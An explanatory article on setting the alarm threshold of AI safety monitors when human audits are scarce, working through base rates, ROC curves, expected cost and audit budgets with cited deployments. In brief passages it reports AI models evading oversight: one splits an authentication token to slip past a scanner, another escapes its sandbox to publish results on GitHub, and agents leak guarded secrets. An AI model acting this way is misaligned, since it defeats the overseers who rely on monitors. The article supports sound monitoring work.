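# Choosing the alarm threshold of an AI safety monitor when human audits are scarce

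## What a monitor's threshold decides

An AI safety monitor is a program or model that scores an AI system's inputs, actions or reasoning for signs of harm. Developers use monitors because safety training alone does not reliably prevent AI systems from doing harm, and the systems now produce far more activity than people can read. The monitor flags anything that scores at or above a chosen threshold, so the choice of threshold determines how much harm the monitor misses and how many false alarms people have to handle.

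The threshold is hard to choose when a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm but few people are available to read the flags. A low threshold misses fewer harms but produces many flags, so the shortage of readers is a reason to set it higher.

### From a score to a flag

A monitor may score a single request, one action, or a trajectory, which is the full record of an AI agent carrying out one task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a fairly typical design. A language model reads what the agent did and rates how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of several such ratings. A human then examines, or audits, any item whose score reaches the threshold.

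Other monitors take much less compute to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model. Gemini already computes those activations to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess each of its own conversations right after replying and include a priority score for human review.

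The choice of threshold depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap and on what happens after the monitor flags an item, but hardly at all on how the monitor works internally.

### What a flag sets off

Some monitors block the actions they flag. Coding agents in production already run under monitors that replace the human who would otherwise approve each action. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) explains that a false alarm from such a monitor blocks a harmless action, and that repeated false alarms halt the work until the user responds. A blocking monitor therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flags 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%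 for its predecessor.

Other flags only send a case to a second, better model. In one version of the Anthropic system, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, two hundred times the share that the finished system flags. The designers could set the first threshold that low because a false alarm at that stage used some extra compute but didn't block a reply. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Cases with low scores pass, cases with high scores count as attacks, and only those in between go to a full language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

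The third response is a human audit, which is the most expensive and the hardest to scale. AI control research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, usually assumes this response. In a standard set-up, a weaker model that developers trust scores the agent's actions, and humans audit the ones with the highest scores. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses an audit budget of 1%, so humans review only the actions with the top 1% of scores. Under such a budget, a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and can push a real attack out of the audit queue.

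### An invented company

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day, 10 of them harmful. The base rate, or share of trajectories that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000. Reviewers can do 200 audits a day at $50 each, and each harm the company misses costs it $100,000. The monitor's scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 0 for harmless trajectories, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes and audit early enough to prevent the harm.

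All of these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and every later section uses them. Real scores are messier, with ratings from 1 to 10 often clustering on a few values, and nobody knows the true base rate. The audit capacity, one trajectory in 500, is also generous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) works through figures that Anthropic has published about the AI agents it uses internally. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts after automated filtering. That is one review for every 2,000 flags, and at most about one for every million transcripts.

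### Four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Every trajectory is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which makes four outcomes. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 2.33 (2.326, to one more place). That lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. It also lies 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so 75% of harmful scores are above it. On an average day the company gets:

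| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 7.5 true positives | 2.5 false negatives, or misses |
| Harmless (99,990) | about 1,000 false positives, or false alarms | about 98,990 true negatives |

Three rates summarise the table. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 1,000 out of 99,990, or 1%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags, here 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 7.5 out of 1,007.5, or about 0.7%.

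So more than 99% of the flags from a monitor with a 1% false positive rate (FPR) are wrong. Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. The FPR is a fraction of the harmless items, while precision, which is below 1% here, is a fraction of the flags.

Moving the threshold changes all three rates together:

| Threshold | FPR | Recall | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
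|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 98% | 15,900 | 9.8 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 2,270 | 8.4 | 0.4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 135 | 5.0 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 33% |

Each pair of FPR and recall is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR over all thresholds. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A monitor that guesses at random has a straight line between these corners as its curve, and the better the monitor, the further its curve bends above that line. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, while raising the curve requires a better monitor.

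*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports how well the model's fast classifier detected harmful requests written to get around a chatbot's safeguards at two thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier had a recall of 88.9% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised recall to 95.5% and the false positive rate to 16.2%.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the invented company, the gap between a harmful and a harmless score is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The chance that this gap is positive, and therefore the AUROC, is about 0.98. The classifier in *CT0* has an AUROC of 0.966.

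Even an AUROC of 0.98 can overstate how useful a monitor is, because it averages the detection rate over every possible false positive rate (FPR), including many that no company could tolerate. With 200 audits for 100,000 trajectories, reviewers run out of audits once the FPR passes about 0.2%. The monitor's performance at higher FPRs counts toward the AUROC but is of no use to them.

### The likelihood ratio

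The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more likely a harmful item is to get that score than a harmless one. For the two bell curves, it is e^(3s − 4.5), where s is the score. At 1.5, halfway between the two means, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. At 2.33 the ratio is about 12, and at 4 it is about 1,800.

Its use comes from Bayes' theorem, which in odds form is a single multiplication:

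odds of harm after seeing the score = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

Before anyone looks at a score, the odds that a trajectory is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. A score of exactly 2.33 raises them to 12 to 10,000, or roughly one chance in 800. The odds always rise with the score here, so the highest-scoring trajectories are the most likely to be harmful, and a single cut-off makes sense. This depends on the two curves having equal spread. If their spreads differ, the odds can fall as the score rises at one end of the scale.

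The same multiplication works for flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by FPR, which is 75 at the threshold of 2.33. Multiplying odds of 1 to 10,000 by 75 gives 75 to 10,000, which is again a precision of 0.7%. Multiplying ratios also shows the benefit of adding a second model. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), has an example with a base rate of 5%. A first stage with 90% recall and a 30% FPR has a ratio of 3, and its precision is 14%. A second stage with 85% recall and a 10% FPR has a ratio of 8.5, and the two together bring precision to 57%. Recall drops to about 77% because both stages must flag a harmful item. These figures assume that the stages make errors independently. Two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always do, the second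 stage adds nothing.

### Why rare harm makes most flags false

The result at 2.33 is an instance of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition it tests for is. Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of healthy people far outnumber 99% of sick people.

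He then imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day and 2 intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 means that only about two thirds of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms are real. He expects the security officer to have stopped paying attention by then. Axelsson concludes that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He acknowledges that his intrusion rate is an assumption, but the argument holds as long as intrusions are very rare.

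Test sets hide the problem because researchers fill them with harmful examples to have something to measure. The one in *CT0* held 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. With a recall of 88.9% and an FPR of 6.7%, about 99% of the flags on that test set are correct. At the same two rates, precision on the invented company's traffic is 0.13%. The classifier is no worse, but precision depends directly on the mix of harmful and harmless items. Recall is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from harmless ones, so neither changes with the mix, provided that the items within each class stay the same.

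Real searches for rare events look much like this. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after finding incidents in which models under test turned out to have internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review further, and the search led back to the four incidents the company already knew about. That is more than two million flagged transcripts per incident, although these figures don't give the scan's exact precision because one incident can span several transcripts.

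For half of its flags to be right, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 4.25, where the monitor catches only one harmful trajectory in ten. The 0.7% precision at a threshold of 2.33 is less bad than it looks, because auditing all 1,007 flags would cost about $50,000 a day, while the 7.5 harms among them would have cost $750,000. The problem is that reviewers can audit only 200 of those flags a day.

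### Four ways to choose

The best threshold depends on what the chooser holds fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which tests a guard for AI agents on 125 hand-labelled actions, takes both a cost-minimising point and a Neyman-Pearson point from one sweep of the threshold. The invented company can choose among four rules, which give thresholds from about 2 to nearly 4 on its scores.

The expected-cost rule assigns a cost to each miss and each audit, then selects the threshold with the lowest total. The Neyman-Pearson rule caps the false positive rate and maximises recall within that cap. The audit-budget rule sets the threshold so that the number of trajectories scoring above it matches the number humans can examine. The F1 rule selects the threshold with the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall, though Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it shifts with the share of harmful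 items in the data.

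## Fixing the unit, the audit budget and the cost of a miss

The company has to decide what counts as one item before it can use any of these rules to set a threshold. For the audit-budget rule, it also has to know how many audits people can do. For the expected-cost rule, it has to put numbers on how bad a miss and a false flag are.

### One action, one trajectory or one task

The invented company scores whole trajectories. A monitor can also score each action as the agent takes it, or all the work on one user's task, which may include several trajectories if the agent fails and restarts. A false positive rate means little without its unit, because the same monitor can have a low rate per action and a high one per trajectory.

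Suppose the monitor flags each harmless action with probability p, independently of the others. It passes one action with probability 1 − p, and all n actions in a harmless trajectory with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it flags the trajectory at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per action, that comes to 23% over five actions, 40% over ten, 64% over twenty and more than 99% over a hundred, which is not many actions for an agent that works for hours.

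Real flags are rarely independent, because whatever makes one action look suspicious often affects the next one too. The trajectory rate is lowest when the monitor flags either every action in a trajectory or none, and it then equals p, the rate per action. It can't be lower, because a share p of trajectories have their first action flagged. The rate is highest when flags fall in the same trajectory as rarely as possible, and with n actions per trajectory it is then np or 1, whichever is smaller. For ten actions at 5%, the trajectory rate can lie anywhere from 5% to 50%, so a rate per action cannot substitute for a rate per task, as Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

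A stricter threshold on each action can reduce the share of harmless trajectories flagged, but it lowers recall. Suppose the scores of single actions followed the same two bell curves, and every trajectory had ten actions, with one harmful action in each harmful trajectory. To flag only 1% of harmless trajectories, the monitor could flag only about 0.1% of harmless actions. The threshold would rise from 2.33 to 3.09, and the monitor would catch 46% of the harmful actions instead of 75%.

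*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured both kinds of rate for one monitor. In the experiment, an AI agent holds a secret, such as a software deployment credential, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses for a while before giving in. At each model call, a probe reads the first agent's activations before the model writes anything and scores how likely the call is to leak the secret.

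Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. On test episodes with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. It flagged 5.5% of calls in the episodes where the agent was pressed for the secret but never revealed it. About a quarter of the calls it flagged were leaks.

Those figures look good if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but much worse if each flag halts the agent. Episodes in which the agent kept the secret had a median of 23 calls, so flagging 5% of calls independently would flag at least one call in about 69% of such episodes. The probe flagged 59% of them, a little fewer because its flags clustered, but halting on each flag would still have stopped most of the agents that kept the secret.

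Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, at which the probe flagged only about one in twenty harmless episodes and caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. This result is somewhat optimistic because he chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen for the same target on the training episodes flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes. Requiring a text-based detector to agree before halting the agent did not help either, as the best such pair caught 9 leaking episodes.

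The unit should be whatever a flag uses up. If a reviewer can judge a flagged call by itself, the company should count calls. It should count trajectories if a flag stops the agent, or if the reviewer has to read the whole record to make sense of one call, since a second flag in that record then adds almost no work.

Some harms also can't be detected from a single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and reassembled them at run time. Each step could pass for ordinary work. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and can pause it. False alarms still compound, because a monitor that rescores a growing trajectory can raise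 one each time. Successive scores share most of their evidence, so the total rate should stay closer to p than to np, but confirming this requires measuring the false-alarm rate per trajectory.

### How many audits a team can do

The audit budget is a short calculation:

audits per day = reviewers × hours each spends on audits ÷ hours per audit

The invented company's 200 audits a day could come from 16 reviewers who each work eight hours, spend 80% of that time on audits, and take half an hour per audit. At $80 an hour per reviewer, each audit costs $50, including paid time spent on other work. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a paper on inspecting security alerts, assumes the same 80% share for analysts, who also write reports and train. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) puts the full cost of a US security analyst at $59 to $101 an hour, depending on seniority, and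 $80 is the middle of that range.

The time per audit is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The closest comparison is probably the security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts about possible attacks on a company's computers. For *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with such a team at a large internet company, where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remained after filtering. In their study of ten practitioners, one high-severity alert took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate.

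It also matters who does the audit. *Agentic Observability* (2026) covers 12 weeks of alerts about Adobe's e-commerce services. Engineers who knew the service took an average of 18 minutes per alert, while support analysts who covered every service took 33 minutes and made less precise diagnoses.

Casoria and colleagues estimate 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. They based these estimates on their own experience and had senior practitioners review them. They avoided most industry figures because those measure elapsed time, including waiting, while a budget has to be based on hours worked.

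An audit budget should also be based on the mean time per audit, though surveys often lead with the median. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor survey, a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes but a mean of about 75, because a few cases run very long. Dividing 100 hours of reviewers' time by the mean gives 80 audits to plan for, while dividing by the median would give 133.

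Some published figures fail a simple check. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation gets 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them and investigates 37%. That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or about two minutes each. Either most investigations are cursory or software does much of the investigating. The survey's sponsor sells an AI product for security teams.

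The audit budget also depends on the threshold. In the large company that Casoria and colleagues model, 208 alerts a day reach analysts and take about 69 hours of work. The 15 most severe make up 7% of the alerts but take 22% of the time. A higher threshold may leave reviewers with a larger share of severe cases, and they would then complete fewer audits than the average time per case at the old threshold implies.

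AI can shorten audits, provided that it is usually right. The system that Li and colleagues built investigates an alert in under four minutes for less than ten cents, and saved practitioners roughly 10 to 20 minutes a case. The tool it replaced reported a high success rate, but only about 65% of its investigations held up when people checked them. Casoria and colleagues give a way to price such errors. Let E be the chance that the AI is right, η the fraction of the usual time that a reviewer then needs, and β the extra work that a wrong answer causes. The time per audit, as a fraction of the time without AI, is:

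E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

Suppose a right answer halves the reviewer's time and a wrong one adds a fifth. The tool then saves about a quarter of the time at 65% accuracy and about 45% at 92%, the accuracy Li and colleagues measured for their own system in experiments. These estimates assume that reviewers notice every wrong answer, which is optimistic when wrong answers are plausible.

A team that uses its whole audit budget every day will be slow, so a company that needs quick audits has to leave some capacity unused. The system in *Two Can Play That Game* receives 1,919 alerts an hour and can process 1,920. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one very fast worker, with alerts arriving at random. The average time from arrival to completion is then 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate), which is one hour here. If only 1,800 alerts arrived each hour, the average would be 30 seconds.

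### What a miss costs

When choosing a threshold, the cost of a miss is the loss that a flag would have prevented, which is often less than the total loss from the harm. The invented company's figure of $100,000 is correct only if an audit comes in time to prevent all of the damage. If audits usually came late and prevented only 30% of the damage, the company should use $30,000.

A late flag can prevent more harm if someone can still undo the action. Restoring a deleted file from a backup may take an afternoon, but information can't be withdrawn once other people have read it. In an internal test at OpenAI, a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several other participants had already used the method in their own entries.

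Speed matters most against an attacker who is still active. Casoria and colleagues cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they entered. In Prophet Security's survey, an alert waits a median of 23 minutes before anyone picks it up and the investigation takes about 45 more, so a typical intruder has moved on before the investigation ends.

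AI agents can act faster still. Raghav's probe works before a call produces any output, so in principle it can stop a leak entirely, but its warning is very short. On his development episodes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 for whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for whether the next one would, and 0.53, close to guessing, for whether the episode would ever leak. A person can act on a one-call warning only if the agent waits for them to respond.

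A late flag can still be very valuable because the company can revoke a leaked credential, look for the same behaviour elsewhere and fix the cause. OpenAI suspended internal use of its long-running model after the early incidents, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model's training before restoring limited access. Catching one harm can therefore prevent several later ones, and the cost of a miss includes losing that chance. This part of the cost is very hard to quantify.

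A single average cost can also hide large differences between harms. If nine of the company's ten daily harms cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $910,000, the average is still $100,000. The company would want a much lower threshold for the kind of behaviour behind the tenth. It can't know in advance which trajectory will cause the $910,000 harm, but a monitor can sort suspicious behaviour into tiers by type and severity, and the company can set a threshold and a cost per miss for each tier.

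### OpenAI's severity tiers

OpenAI uses tiers like this to monitor the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it disclosed that a model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, was reading nearly all of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning and actions. More severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes.

According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The moderate-severity alerts averaged about seven a day, or at most one per 10,000 trajectories. At half an hour each, they would take one reviewer less than four hours a day, although an incident-response team may well spend longer on a serious case.

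These numbers don't give the monitor's recall. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, plus others that nobody reported. But employees report only what they notice, so this comparison would not reveal a harm that both they and the monitor missed.

The monitor described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assigns a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. The card reports that only false positives and synthetic tests had triggered level 4, so past incidents cannot be used to estimate the cost of missing a real case.

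OpenAI predicted how its new model GPT-6 Astra would behave by having it redo the last turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks and running the monitor on the results. The monitor rated 34 of them (0.063%) at level 3 or above and 13.62% at level 1 or 2, which mostly cover behaviour such as overstating success.

At those rates, the invented company's 100,000 daily trajectories would produce 63 flags at level 3 or above and about 13,600 at the lower levels. Its reviewers could audit all of the severe flags and about 1% of the others. The workload would therefore depend heavily on where the company draws the line between tiers. It would also depend on the model, since the same monitor raised 73 severe flags on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, more than twice as many as on the newer model for the same tasks. These are flags on single simulated turns, not confirmed harms in complete trajectories, so the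 rates are only a rough guide to an audit queue.

### What a false flag costs

If a false flag interrupts someone's work, the harm includes that interruption as well as the reviewer's lost time. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra, and the system can pause or end a conversation. In *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI asks users to compare the findings with what they wanted and to check what the agent has recently done. Users can sometimes let it continue. In other cases, such as on mobile, they get no detailed explanation and cannot resume the chat.

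Recovering from a false flag is harder in software that calls the model directly. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Stopping it does not undo earlier actions, so someone has to check the half-finished job. After a false flag, the user can therefore lose the rest of the task, plus the time it takes to confirm that nothing went wrong.

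Audits can also reduce privacy, since a stranger may read confidential work. Some customers pay for or insist on arrangements under which the provider keeps none of their data. OpenAI can't give these customers a detailed explanation of a stopped chat, and a human auditor would have little to read. For this traffic, the company may have to rely on automatic responses or the customer's own staff.

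The company pays for an audit only when someone reads a flag, but it pays for an interruption every time the monitor raises a flag. At a threshold of 2.33, the invented company has about 1,000 false flags a day and can audit only 200 flags. If each false flag paused an agent and wasted $20 of a user's time, the interruptions would cost $20,000 a day, twice as much as the audits.

Making false alarms easier to recover from also makes a lower threshold more practical. OpenAI's internal monitor for long-running agents lets the user review a paused session and continue it after a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

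The cost of running the monitor doesn't affect the choice of threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost of monitoring Astra's external traffic as "significant", but the monitor has to score every trajectory wherever the threshold is set. The invented company's monitor only adds flagged trajectories to a queue and never pauses an agent, so, leaving privacy aside, a false flag costs $50 if someone reads it and nothing otherwise.

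## Setting the threshold by expected cost

To apply the expected-cost rule, suppose for now that the invented company could buy as many audits as it wanted at $50 each. On an average day it would pay:

| Threshold | Flags | Cost of audits | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 100,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 6,690 | $334,000 | $67,000 | $401,000 |
| 2 | 2,280 | $114,000 | $159,000 | $273,000 |
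| 2.5 | 628 | $31,000 | $309,000 | $340,000 |
| 3 | 140 | $7,000 | $500,000 | $507,000 |
| Audit nothing | 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The total is lowest, at about $272,000, when the threshold is 2.04. A short calculation gives the same threshold as trial and error would, and it also shows which numbers the threshold depends on.

### The cut-off probability

Take one trajectory that has a probability p of being harmful. If the company audits it and it turns out to be harmless, the company is worse off by some amount c_FP than if it had left the trajectory alone. If the company leaves it alone and it turns out to be harmful, the company is worse off by c_FN than if it had done the audit. Auditing is cheaper on average when

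p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to the Bayes rule for this decision:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

Both costs are measured relative to the correct decision. For the invented company, an audit costs c = $50 and, if the trajectory is harmful, prevents a loss of L = $100,000. A needless audit wastes $50, so c_FP is c. A miss loses $100,000 but saves the $50 audit, so c_FN is L − c, or $99,950. The denominator is then L, and the cut-off is c/L, or 0.0005. The company should audit any trajectory with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful.

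Using the full $100,000 for c_FN would hardly change this result, but the same mistake matters when the loss is closer to the price of an audit. For a loss of $100, it would lower the cut-off from the correct 50% to 33%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns about a related mistake in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. A refusal moves no money, so in cash terms both kinds of refusal should cost the same. The dataset's costs still give the right cut-off, which depends only on the difference in cost between the right and wrong decision for each kind of applicant, but they give the wrong totals. A bank with one case of each of the four outcomes ends up 8 units poorer than a bank with four repaid loans,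 while the dataset's costs imply a difference of 6. A company that wants to know its total cost therefore has to count the audits of harmful trajectories too, as the table above does.

The cut-off can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the purchase, it loses the whole amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The company should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%.

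The same applies to an AI company whose harms differ in size, as in the earlier case of nine daily harms at $10,000 each and one at $910,000. If the monitor scores the two kinds separately, with the usual bell curves for each, the best threshold is 2.84 for the smaller harms and 2.07 for the large one. The large harm is one-ninth as frequent, which raises its threshold, but it costs 91 times as much, which lowers the threshold by more. Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* that if the loss in each case is unknown, the company has to estimate both the cost and the probability.

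### From a probability to a score

Most monitors don't output the probability of harm, so the company has to convert its cut-off into a score. It can use the likelihood ratio for this. In odds form the cut-off is c_FP to c_FN, so by Bayes' theorem the monitor should flag a score when

likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × c_FP ÷ c_FN

For the company, that is 9,999 × 50 ÷ 99,950, or 5.0. On the company's curves, the likelihood ratio reaches 5 at a score of 2.04.

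This formula comes from signal detection theory, the study of how an observer should decide whether a faint signal is present. The theory dates from papers published in 1954, including one by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Green and Swets set it out in a 1966 book. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the cut-off from an observer's gains and losses, and shows that the effects of rarity and cost add together when the two curves are normal with equal spread. The company's threshold starts at 1.5, halfway between the two means. The rarity of harm raises it by 3.07 and the high cost of a miss lowers it by 2.53, which gives 2.04. If a miss cost the same as a false alarm, the threshold would be 4.57 and the monitor would catch only about 6% of harms.

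Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. A strict criterion makes sense because bombs are very rare, but a loose one makes sense because missing a bomb is disastrous. He cites evidence that people are bad at finding the best criterion when one outcome is much rarer than the other, which is a good reason to calculate a monitor's threshold instead of adjusting it by feel.

At a threshold of 2.04, the monitor has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. It flags about 2,090 trajectories a day, of which about 1 in 250 is harmful. A trajectory that just reaches the threshold has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful, so auditing it prevents an average loss of $50, which equals the cost of the audit. Auditing higher-scoring trajectories prevents much larger losses on average for the same $50.

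But 2,090 flags a day is about ten times what the company's reviewers can audit. At the current rate of 12.5 audits per reviewer per day, the company would need about 167 reviewers instead of 16. The rule sets the cost of every audit at $50. That is too low once the reviewers are fully booked, because each extra audit then displaces another. The full cost is $50 plus the shadow price, which is the loss that one more audit would avert minus the audit's $50 cost.

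Some monitors do output a probability, but it may be correct only for the data that developers used to train or calibrate them. If half of that data was harmful, the company has to correct for the real base rate. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which in odds form is again one multiplication:

odds in use = odds on the old data × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds on the old data)

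On balanced data the old base-rate odds are 1, so a cut-off of 0.05% in deployment corresponds to a reported probability of 83%. A company that forgot the correction and flagged every reported probability above 0.05% would flag about 85% of its traffic. The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful items has changed, not the kinds of items within each class.

Other scores rank items well but are poor probabilities. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the threshold for such scores by experiment, which also makes sense for a language model's ratings from 1 to 10. The company can try each threshold on labelled examples, measure the two error rates, and calculate the total cost using the base rate it expects in use. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool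 for tuning a threshold to gains and costs that the user specifies.

### Lines of equal cost

The same calculation has a simple picture on the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per item of an operating point as

base rate × (1 − recall) × c_FN + (1 − base rate) × FPR × c_FP

All the points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope is

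(1 − base rate) × c_FP ÷ (base rate × c_FN)

For the company, this slope is 5. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds about 1,000 audits a day and costs $50,000, so it has to raise recall by at least five points, catching half a harm more a day, to pay for itself. Lines closer to the top left corner of the plot have lower costs, and the best operating point is where the curve touches the lowest-cost line it can reach. The slope of an ROC curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of that score, so the best threshold is again 2.04.

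The picture is most useful for a monitor with only a few thresholds. Its ROC curve is a handful of points, and the company should keep lowering the threshold as long as the line to the next point is steeper than 5. Any point that lies below a line joining two others can be ignored, since one of those two is at least as cheap. For the cybersecurity classifier in *CT0*, the line from the 0.3 threshold to the 0.2 threshold has a slope of only 0.7. With the company's base rate and audit price, the lower threshold would be worth using only if a missed harm cost more than about $720,000.

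### The weights behind Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind used a version of this rule for probes that detect when Gemini users ask for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that they chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of three error rates. They put a weight of 5 on missed attacks, 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, and 2 on false alarms for hard harmless cases, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. They wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary request, but could accept an occasional false alarm on a harmless request that looks like an attack.

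A ratio of 50 to 5 looks as though a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. But these weights apply to error rates, and a false positive rate covers far more items than a miss rate does. Matching the weights to the formula for expected cost gives

c_FN ÷ c_FP = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

A miss therefore counts as about 1,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 100 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A false alarm would count for more than a miss only if more than one request in eleven were an attack.

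The invented company's costs make a miss equal to about 2,000 false alarms. The Gemini weights count a miss half as heavily relative to a false alarm, which corresponds to a slope of 10. On the company's curves, that slope would put the threshold at 2.27, with a recall of 77%.

Kramár and colleagues did not base their weights on estimates of damage. They first gave misses a weight of 1, which makes one miss equal to about 200 false alarms at the same base rate, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. After the change, the probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short attacks instead of 16.7%, but its false positive rate on short ordinary requests rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. It gained about 17 points of recall for each added point of false positives, which is worthwhile at a slope of 10 but not at the original slope of 50. The comparison is rough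 because the team also reselected the best of 100 training runs under each set of weights.

As printed, the formula gives each dataset its own weight, so anyone who reuses the method and adds a second set of attacks will double the total weight on misses. The team chose the threshold on validation data with one set of ordinary requests and one set of attacks, so the ratio of weights there was 50 to 5. That data had no hard harmless cases, so their weight of 2 did not affect the threshold.

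The test data had two sets of ordinary requests and five sets of attacks. The printed formula would change the ratio to 100 to 25 and make a miss count as about 2,500 false alarms. The published test errors fit the weights only if one first averages the error rates within each kind of data, which restores the ratio of 50 to 5.

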